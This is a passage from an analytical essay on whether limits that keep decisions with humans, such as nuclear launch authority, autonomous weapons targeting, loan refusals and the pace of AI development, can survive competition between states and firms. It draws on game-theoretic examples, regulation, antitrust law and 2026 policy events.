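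In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counted between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and found that they abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

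Not all of Maas's cases show the kind of restraint at issue here. Some governments dropped a project because it cost too much or duplicated another weapon, and others because officials quarrelled. He thinks moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure made the difference in only a few cases. Abandoning a nuclear programme is a much smaller sacrifice for a country with a nuclear-armed ally than for one that faces a nuclear-armed enemy alone.

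#### Which cases go missing

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built. They may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

There are also biases in the opposite direction, which can make restraint look more common than it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a search that begins with brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. That is a sensible way to find examples of restraint, but it can't show how often restraint fails. Thirty examples would be encouraging if people had faced 40 such temptations, but discouraging if they had faced 4,000. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. Some apparent successes may also be secret failures. Before the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program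 was exposed, a survey would have counted it among the countries that had given up such weapons.

The lists therefore show that restraint is possible, and sometimes why, but they are less useful for estimating how likely it is. Maas is cautious about applying the reasons for past restraint to AI. States found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI has these features only weakly, if at all. It makes money at every stage, and many companies and countries work on it at once.

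These collections mostly concern whole technologies. A state that reserves a decision for people gives up less than one that forgoes a technology, since it can still build the software and use it for everything else.

### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest example of a decision reserved for humans, and the agreement is between the two states that people most often describe as rivals in AI.

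Neither country gave up much. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between them, so a computer that ordered retaliation instantly could save a few minutes. Those minutes matter only if an attack would otherwise destroy the weapons before anyone could fire them. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait, find out what happened and still strike back. A country with a few missiles in known locations would face much stronger pressure to automate.

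Neither government can check the other's promise, because that would mean examining the other's most secret computers. But each has a good reason to keep its promise whatever the other does. A state that handed the decision to software would itself bear much of the risk of a false alarm, because the enemy would retaliate.

However, the agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the work that leads up to it, so states could weaken the limit without violating the agreement. Software might sort the warning signals, estimate how likely an attack is and recommend a response, leaving a president ten minutes to accept or reject it. The president would still decide, but might have no independent way to judge the advice, and would then be little more of a safeguard than the people in Critch's example who were under orders to retaliate.

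### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The American limit on ordinary weapons is weaker than many people suppose. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of new weapons to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

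Officials often describe a stricter practice. After Bloomberg asked about a revised manual on choosing targets, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing the Bloomberg story, reports that the manual contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

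The military approved the manual in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to go further and adopt completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A presidential memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

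The manual describes a possible future and repeats that commanders remain responsible, so it doesn't itself abandon human control. But it prepares the argument for doing so. Expecting that a rival might abandon control first is enough to make that argument, as it was for the two lenders' boards.

It is hard to say how much advantage the present rule gives up, because a rule that allows whatever level of judgment is "appropriate" may forbid very little. People also disagree about what it covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a gap in the Pentagon's plans: nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement makes the rule hard to check, and a rival can't match a limit whose content is unclear.

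If Legro is right, the armed forces' beliefs about autonomy will matter as much as the text of the directive. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead it (C4ISRNET, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

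Gas had no comparable sponsor in the British or German forces. Officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons will plan for them, request funding for them and have options ready in a crisis, as the bomber commanders did in 1940. The new command might also develop careful habits, since its officers may learn the weapons' faults by working closely with them. Its creation is still a reason to expect more pressure on the limit from within the government, whatever China or Russia does.

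Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare did not change this policy. Unlike a state's limit, which covers its whole army, a supplier's limit covers only its own product.

### When jamming cuts the link

The war in Ukraine puts immediate pressure on both armies to give up human control of their weapons. Both fly large numbers of small explosive drones, which an operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Both also jam radio signals, and the jamming is often strongest near the target. A drone that flies 20 metres a second and loses its link 400 metres from its target travels the last 20 seconds with no one in control.

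Software can take over for those last seconds. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the drone follows the marked shape until it hits. A person still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle.

Whether an army would keep a limit can depend on how the limit is worded. In an invented example, an army launches 100 drones, jamming cuts the link to 60 of them on the final approach, and the other 40 all hit. If software guides half of the 60 to their targets, the army gets 70 hits instead of 40. Under a rule that an operator must stay in control until impact, the army would lose 30 of those 70 hits, which few armies at war would accept. Under a rule that a person must choose each target, it would keep all 70, because the rule would affect only drones that lose contact before the operator has chosen a target.

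The second rule puts an army at less of a disadvantage now, but better jamming would increase that disadvantage. If operators began to lose contact ten kilometres from the front, an army that insisted on human choice could hardly use its radio-controlled drones, whereas a rival without the rule could send its own to search an area and attack whatever looked like a tank. A limit can therefore become a greater disadvantage when the enemy disrupts communications, even if the software doesn't improve.

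Armies can also spend money on equipment that keeps people in control. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but the operator sees the target until impact. Armies adopt these drones because they hit more often, and human control is a by-product. This is one of the few cases where the more competitive option preserves the limit.

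Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of drone made an attack. A News points out that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved. A drone's wreckage may show that it carried guidance software, but not whether the software or an operator picked the target. A Ukrainian commander who kept strict human control could not know whether the opposing Russian unit did the same, and would probably have little reason to expect it.

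### Approving targets in the Iran war

The American military used AI, including Anthropic's models, for work that led up to strikes in the 2026 Iran war. According to the Pentagon, people made every decision to attack. Unlike a drone that chooses its own target, this arrangement would be legal under almost any ban on autonomous weapons. Competition is more likely to weaken human control over these decisions than to end it.

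The software is meant to reduce the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and the 2026 manual predicts that AI will increase the pace of operations, but people don't read any faster. Suppose five officers, each working ten hours a day, check every target that the software proposes. With 100 targets a day, they can spend half an hour on each. With 1,000, they have three minutes. Nobody has ordered them to be less careful, and a person still approves every strike, but they have time for little more than a look at the software's summary. The manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and notes that AI can process intelligence far faster and on a far larger scale than people can.

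During the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The Bloomberg story doesn't attribute the strike to AI, and several targeting experts told its reporters that more automation might prevent such mistakes. For example, a program could compare every proposed target with public maps and alert a person if it found a school.

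That complicates the case for reserving decisions for people. If people working alone would fail to notice the school, a limit that kept software out of the process would lead to civilian deaths as well as slower decisions. The experiments on human and machine judgment suggest dividing the work, with software checking maps while officers weigh what the maps don't show. This protects civilians only if an alert stops the strike until someone has investigated it. An army under time pressure might prefer a system that records the alert and lets the strike proceed.

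An enemy can see where the missiles land, but it can't verify whether an officer spent half an hour or three minutes on the decision. The United States therefore gets no restraint from its enemies in return for careful review. It needs its own reasons to take the time, such as obeying the law of war, not wasting missiles and avoiding the political damage of killing children.

### A hundred states and a veto

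Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban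 AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

The conference settled on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start at once, called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. States had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the mandate doesn't require any army to change what it does, either before or after 2028.

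The number of states that support a limit is weak evidence of how many would keep it if it put them at a disadvantage. In October, 163 states voted in a UN committee for a call to negotiate an instrument. Many of them have no advanced autonomous weapons and no prospect of building any, so they would give up almost nothing and would gain if stronger countries were bound. Support from a country that could build such weapons and expects to need them is stronger evidence.

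Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). At the same time, a former Ukrainian defence minister was launching what C4ISRNET called a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots. These positions are compatible because a government in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely prefer a rule that binds both armies and still refuse to follow it alone while the enemy is attacking with drones.

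## Can law or agreement protect a limit from competition?

The two lenders in the prisoner's dilemma would gain from a rule that binds them both, like a government that wants a weapons ban but won't follow one alone. A law can bind both lenders by making it expensive to drop the hearings.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose a regulator fines any lender that refuses an applicant without a hearing. With the game's original payoffs, a lender that drops the limit gains 2 if the other keeps it (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the other has dropped it (1 instead of 0). An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the limit the better choice in either case. Both lenders end up with 3, and neither pays the fine.

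A smaller penalty can leave a conscientious lender worse off than no penalty. If the expected penalty is 1.5, a lender still gains by dropping its limit while the other keeps its own, because it gets 3.5 instead of 3. The other lender would then get −0.5 by dropping its limit too and 0 by keeping its hearings, so it keeps them and loses business. Without the penalty, both would have dropped their limits and the second lender would have received 1.

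Regulators miss many violations, so what matters is

expected penalty = chance of being caught × fine

The fine must exceed 8 if the regulator catches one violation in four, and 20 if it catches one in ten. A lender with less than 20 can't pay the larger fine.

The fine also has to rise with the gain from a violation. Suppose better software raises the payoff for dropping the limit alone from 5 to 9. If one violation in four is caught, the fine must now exceed 24, and a lender facing a fine of 8 would still gain on average by dropping the limit. California's law on advanced AI caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act instead allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of its duties on high-risk AI, so the maximum grows with the company.

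A fine doesn't deter a rival that the law doesn't cover. If only the first lender faces the penalty, the second drops its limit and gets 5, while the first keeps its hearings and gets nothing. A law therefore protects a limit from competition only if it covers the rivals that could take the holder's business, violations are discovered often enough, and the penalty exceeds the gain after allowing for the chance of escape.

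### Promises that bind once made

A regulator who doesn't know whether a practice is dangerous may fine firms for taking risks worth taking. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled a way to avoid this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, each developer chooses whether to promise to be careful, and only those that break a promise face a sanction.

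Two developers race through 100 steps towards a prize of 10,000. In the main example, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If both finish together, they split the prize. A careless winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each developer's average payoff per round, ignoring some small costs and revenues along the way, is roughly as follows.

| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
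|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

A careful developer with a careless rival loses the race and gets almost nothing. When the risk is 20%, both developers do better if both are careless, because they reach the prize sooner. When it is 50%, both would do better if both were careful, but neither wants to be the only careful one, which is the same trap the two lenders face. At this speed, the trap covers risks between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, carelessness is unattractive enough that careful developers prevail without help, although this no longer happens at any risk level once there are enough competitors.

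Suppose each developer now offers to be careful if its rival promises the same, and to race if the rival refuses. At a risk of 50%, accepting is worth 50, while refusing leads to a careless race worth 37.5. At a risk of 20%, refusing is worth 60, so the developers make no promises, and nobody punishes them.

A developer may still promise and then cheat. In the model, a sanction slows the cheat down. If it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the cheat loses to a careful rival moving at 1. The rival can impose the sanction itself, but doing so slows the rival too. If its speed drops by 0.3, it still wins at 0.7. But if punishing slows the rival as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

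Han and colleagues modelled these strategies in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns most. With an effective sanction, open risk-takers took over when the risk was low, and careful developers took over when it was intermediate or high. Punishing every risk-taker, whether or not they had made a promise, suppressed risk-taking even where both developers would have gained from it. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanction.

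In this model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, so racing counts as beneficial whenever the racers benefit. That overstates the case for racing if a disaster would hurt bystanders. Under this scheme, a lender that openly declined to promise hearings would face no sanction, and its applicants would still not get hearings. The scheme also requires careful parties to be willing to race when a rival refuses to promise, which a lender with a moral objection to automated loan refusals can't do.

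Some existing law works in a similar way. Tam explains in *United States* that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can fine a developer for not following the framework it wrote. American consumer protection law also prohibits deceptive claims, so a chat company that said it did not optimize for time spent but secretly did could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

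Both arrangements make a voluntary promise risky to break, but they let the company decide what to promise. It can write a framework so vague that it is hard to violate. It can also rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause training. Penalties for broken promises discourage a company from secretly weakening a limit but do little to stop it from openly dropping one.

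### Does the strict rule spread, or the lax one?

Companies with self-imposed limits often operate in several jurisdictions, as do their rivals, and governments compete for business much as firms do. According to the race-to-the-bottom thesis, governments loosen their rules to attract companies or keep them from leaving.

Competition between states weakened legal limits on credit card interest rates in the United States. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate that its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its cap on interest rates, Citibank moved its credit card business there in 1981, and Delaware changed its own law to attract banks. Other states could keep their caps, but the caps no longer protected residents who carried an out-of-state card.

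Trade can also spread strict rules, as it did with car emissions standards. Federal law let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt California's. Manufacturers wanted to sell in such a large market, and designing one car that met the stricter standards was often cheaper than designing two. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules through trade the "California effect".

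The interest cap depended on where the bank was located, so a bank could escape it by moving. The emissions standard applied where the car was sold, and a manufacturer couldn't escape it by building the car elsewhere. A rule that required hearings for every borrower living in a state, wherever the lender is based, would also be hard to escape without giving up that state's borrowers.

Research on workers' rights supports both theories. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for unions and collective bargaining tended to have stronger labour laws, but the link to how they treated workers in practice was weaker. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over a similar period and found that weaker labour standards in some countries went with weaker standards in others,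 more clearly in enforcement than in legislation.

The countries in both studies may have been responding to something else they had in common. But together the studies suggest a national form of dilution, in which trade can improve the text of a country's laws while competition for investment weakens their enforcement.

The California effect may be weak for decisions reserved for people. A car manufacturer saves money by building the same car for every state, but a lender can change a setting to send applicants in one state to an officer and everyone else to the software. A rule about what a chatbot may be trained to maximize seems more likely to spread, because developing a separate advanced model for one state would be very expensive. Even then, a company might train one model under the strict rule and cheaply adjust a copy for use elsewhere.

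### Keeping a person in the cockpit, and in the personnel office

Airlines in the United States and the EU must have at least two pilots on large passenger jets. Aircraft manufacturers have explored letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which could mean fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this was as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anybody noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot woken in an emergency also needs time to become fully alert.

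This rule meets the three conditions unusually well. A foreign airline needs permission to fly in, so a government can keep out a rival that flies with only one pilot. An inspector can count pilots, and a crew member can report a flight that left with only one. An airline that broke the rule could lose its right to fly, which is worth far more than the second pilot's salary. Airlines can therefore compete fiercely on fares and still keep a second pilot.

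However, the agency objected on safety grounds, and that objection would disappear if cockpits improved enough for one pilot to be as safe as two. Legal protection based on safety lasts only as long as the evidence supports it, unless lawmakers value a human presence for its own sake.

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2025. Fired workers have a strong reason to complain, which helps expose violations, but they may not know how the employer made the decision. Employers can also weaken a ban on decisions by AI alone, because they can comply by having a manager glance at the software's recommendation before approving each dismissal.

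Courts can make a legal limit harder to evade. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's highest court considered the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates scores but doesn't decide who gets a loan. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender that relies on the score this way can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee make the final decision.

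The EU has been slower to apply its newer law. Its AI Act classifies software for credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk and requires, among other things, that people be able to oversee it effectively. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Officials attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and to some member states not having appointed enforcement authorities. These were real problems, since a company can't easily prove compliance with a standard that doesn't exist. But the delay was also part of a package meant to reduce companies' costs and make Europe more competitive, and large European companies had lobbied for a pause. Both the practical problems and the concern about competitiveness probably contributed. The European Commission had first proposed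 that the duties start once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but delay the duties even if the standards are ready early.

Competition between countries can weaken a legal limit before it takes effect. For 16 months, a European lender that pays for careful oversight of its software will compete with lenders that aren't yet required to.

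### Nine hours in September

AI companies have tried to agree on restraint among themselves. In July 2026, the leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed his position within nine hours.

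Amodei's first proposal was to give outside evaluators lasting access to AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see training records that customers and competitors never see. In the lenders' game, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 80% would reduce the necessary fine from 8 to 2.5. But evaluators need a rule to check the company against and somebody with the power to act on what they find.

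Amodei also wanted common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. In its prospectus, Anthropic leaves these to the industry as a whole, but an agreement among companies to slow down raises problems under antitrust law.

#### When restraint looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, outright and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. He argues that a coordinated pause might be the most useful agreement AI companies could make, but a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust offence.

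The Supreme Court has rejected an argument much like the one for protecting limits from competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the court ruled that the society couldn't defend a restraint by claiming competition itself was harmful. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents officials from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

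The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts weigh a qualifying project's effects instead of condemning it outright, and successful plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise describes the existing protection as partial. Felstead proposes extending protection to temporary, reviewable restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability.

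Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver. Altman said OpenAI didn't need one to begin safety work, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

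These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the companies were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Sharing details of a security flaw resembles the sharing of cyberattack information that American authorities accepted in 2014, while agreeing on release dates or the pace of innovation is much closer to cartel behavior. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws this distinction and reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that legitimate safety work needs an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance.

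Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Each company is allowed to slow down on its own, so the plaintiffs will have to show that four public statements amounted to an agreement. Still, executives have a reason to say less about restraint if they know that a supportive post could become evidence.

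The two lenders would face a similar problem. Each may decide on its own to keep its hearings, but if they promise each other never to automate refusals, a court might treat that as an agreement not to offer cheaper loans. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's two disputed uses, the government could have accused them of a boycott. American antitrust law still lets companies lobby together for a law that binds them all, which makes legislation a safer route to a common limit than a private agreement.

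### One page at the White House

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and his administration preferred a voluntary pledge to legislation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor their models in training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then review both, and a committee of independent directors would ensure that the company fixes any problems.

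Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also leaves out the rest of the industry. Its controls concern hacking and biological and chemical threats. They don't reserve any decision for people, stop a company from optimizing for attention, or set a speed for development.

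The main progress by early December was a timetable that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

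On the same day, the Justice Department gave the accord a little legal weight. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department cited the accord in a memo on how companies should control their use of AI. A company under investigation might find it harder to explain why its controls fell short of the accord it had signed. But the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

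Individual states have gone further. Tam reports that New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would add mandatory audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Like the accord, the state laws mostly help outsiders find out what a developer is doing. That would make a limit on optimization easier to enforce if a legislature adopted one.

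### How much slower can one country go?

Amodei accepted that rivals abroad restrict what American companies can agree on. If those companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects will overtake them. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the companies' best common pace took 51 months longer than a race. An eight-month American lead would cover less than a sixth of that delay.

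David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same objection more bluntly and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their call was just another attempt to get rules that favour them. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to go first doesn't prove bad faith. But Sacks is right that a company can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up.

Chinese state media were also suspicious. *China Daily* compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint has some force, because Amodei also wrote in his essay about widening America's lead, and a country has little reason to join an agreement designed partly to keep it behind.

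Amodei proposed starting with the easiest agreements. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest to agree on. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War caps on missiles. But inspectors could count many of those missiles in satellite images, whereas a faster training method may leave no trace outside the company that uses it.

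The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, as several were in 1939 and 1940. It doesn't limit what either country may build or hand over to AI. At best, the dialogue could lead to rules that meet the condition of coverage, but they would still need a way to detect violations.

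### Who gains from a common rule?

Critics of common rules suspect that large companies want them in order to keep out small ones. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing rules under a waiver. One expert on the Chamber's panel noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

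How much a rule favours large companies depends on how its cost varies with company size. A $5 million annual audit would take 5% of revenue from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, but less than 0.01% from a company with $67 billion, while a rule that requires hearings costs a small lender roughly as much per refusal as a large one. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as California did by applying its main requirements to large developers. But an exemption reduces the rule's coverage, which matters more if a small firm can build something as dangerous as a large one.

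Concentration may even make limits easier to keep, because fewer firms can mean less pressure to cut corners. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms made the race more dangerous. But this is a poor reason to protect incumbents, because their customers could pay more and would depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

Common rules can also preserve a mistake. Suppose officers turn out to be more prejudiced than the software, so hearings hurt some of the applicants they were meant to help. If only one lender requires hearings, borrowers and researchers can compare it with others, but a law requiring hearings everywhere removes that comparison.

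Lawmakers can reduce this danger by allowing supervised trials or by giving a rule an expiry date. Aviation shows that a rule requiring people to do a job can still change. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981, an American presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Advocates of a smaller crew had to make their case to a regulator before airlines could save the cost of the third crew member.

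Trials can't settle whether applicants deserve to be heard, so lawmakers have to decide, and they may reasonably change their minds. Several of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance from officials to an exemption passed by Congress. One reasoned that officials can more easily amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes. But the flexibility that lets a government quickly correct a mistaken requirement for hearings also lets it suspend a sound one when domestic lenders complain about foreign rivals.
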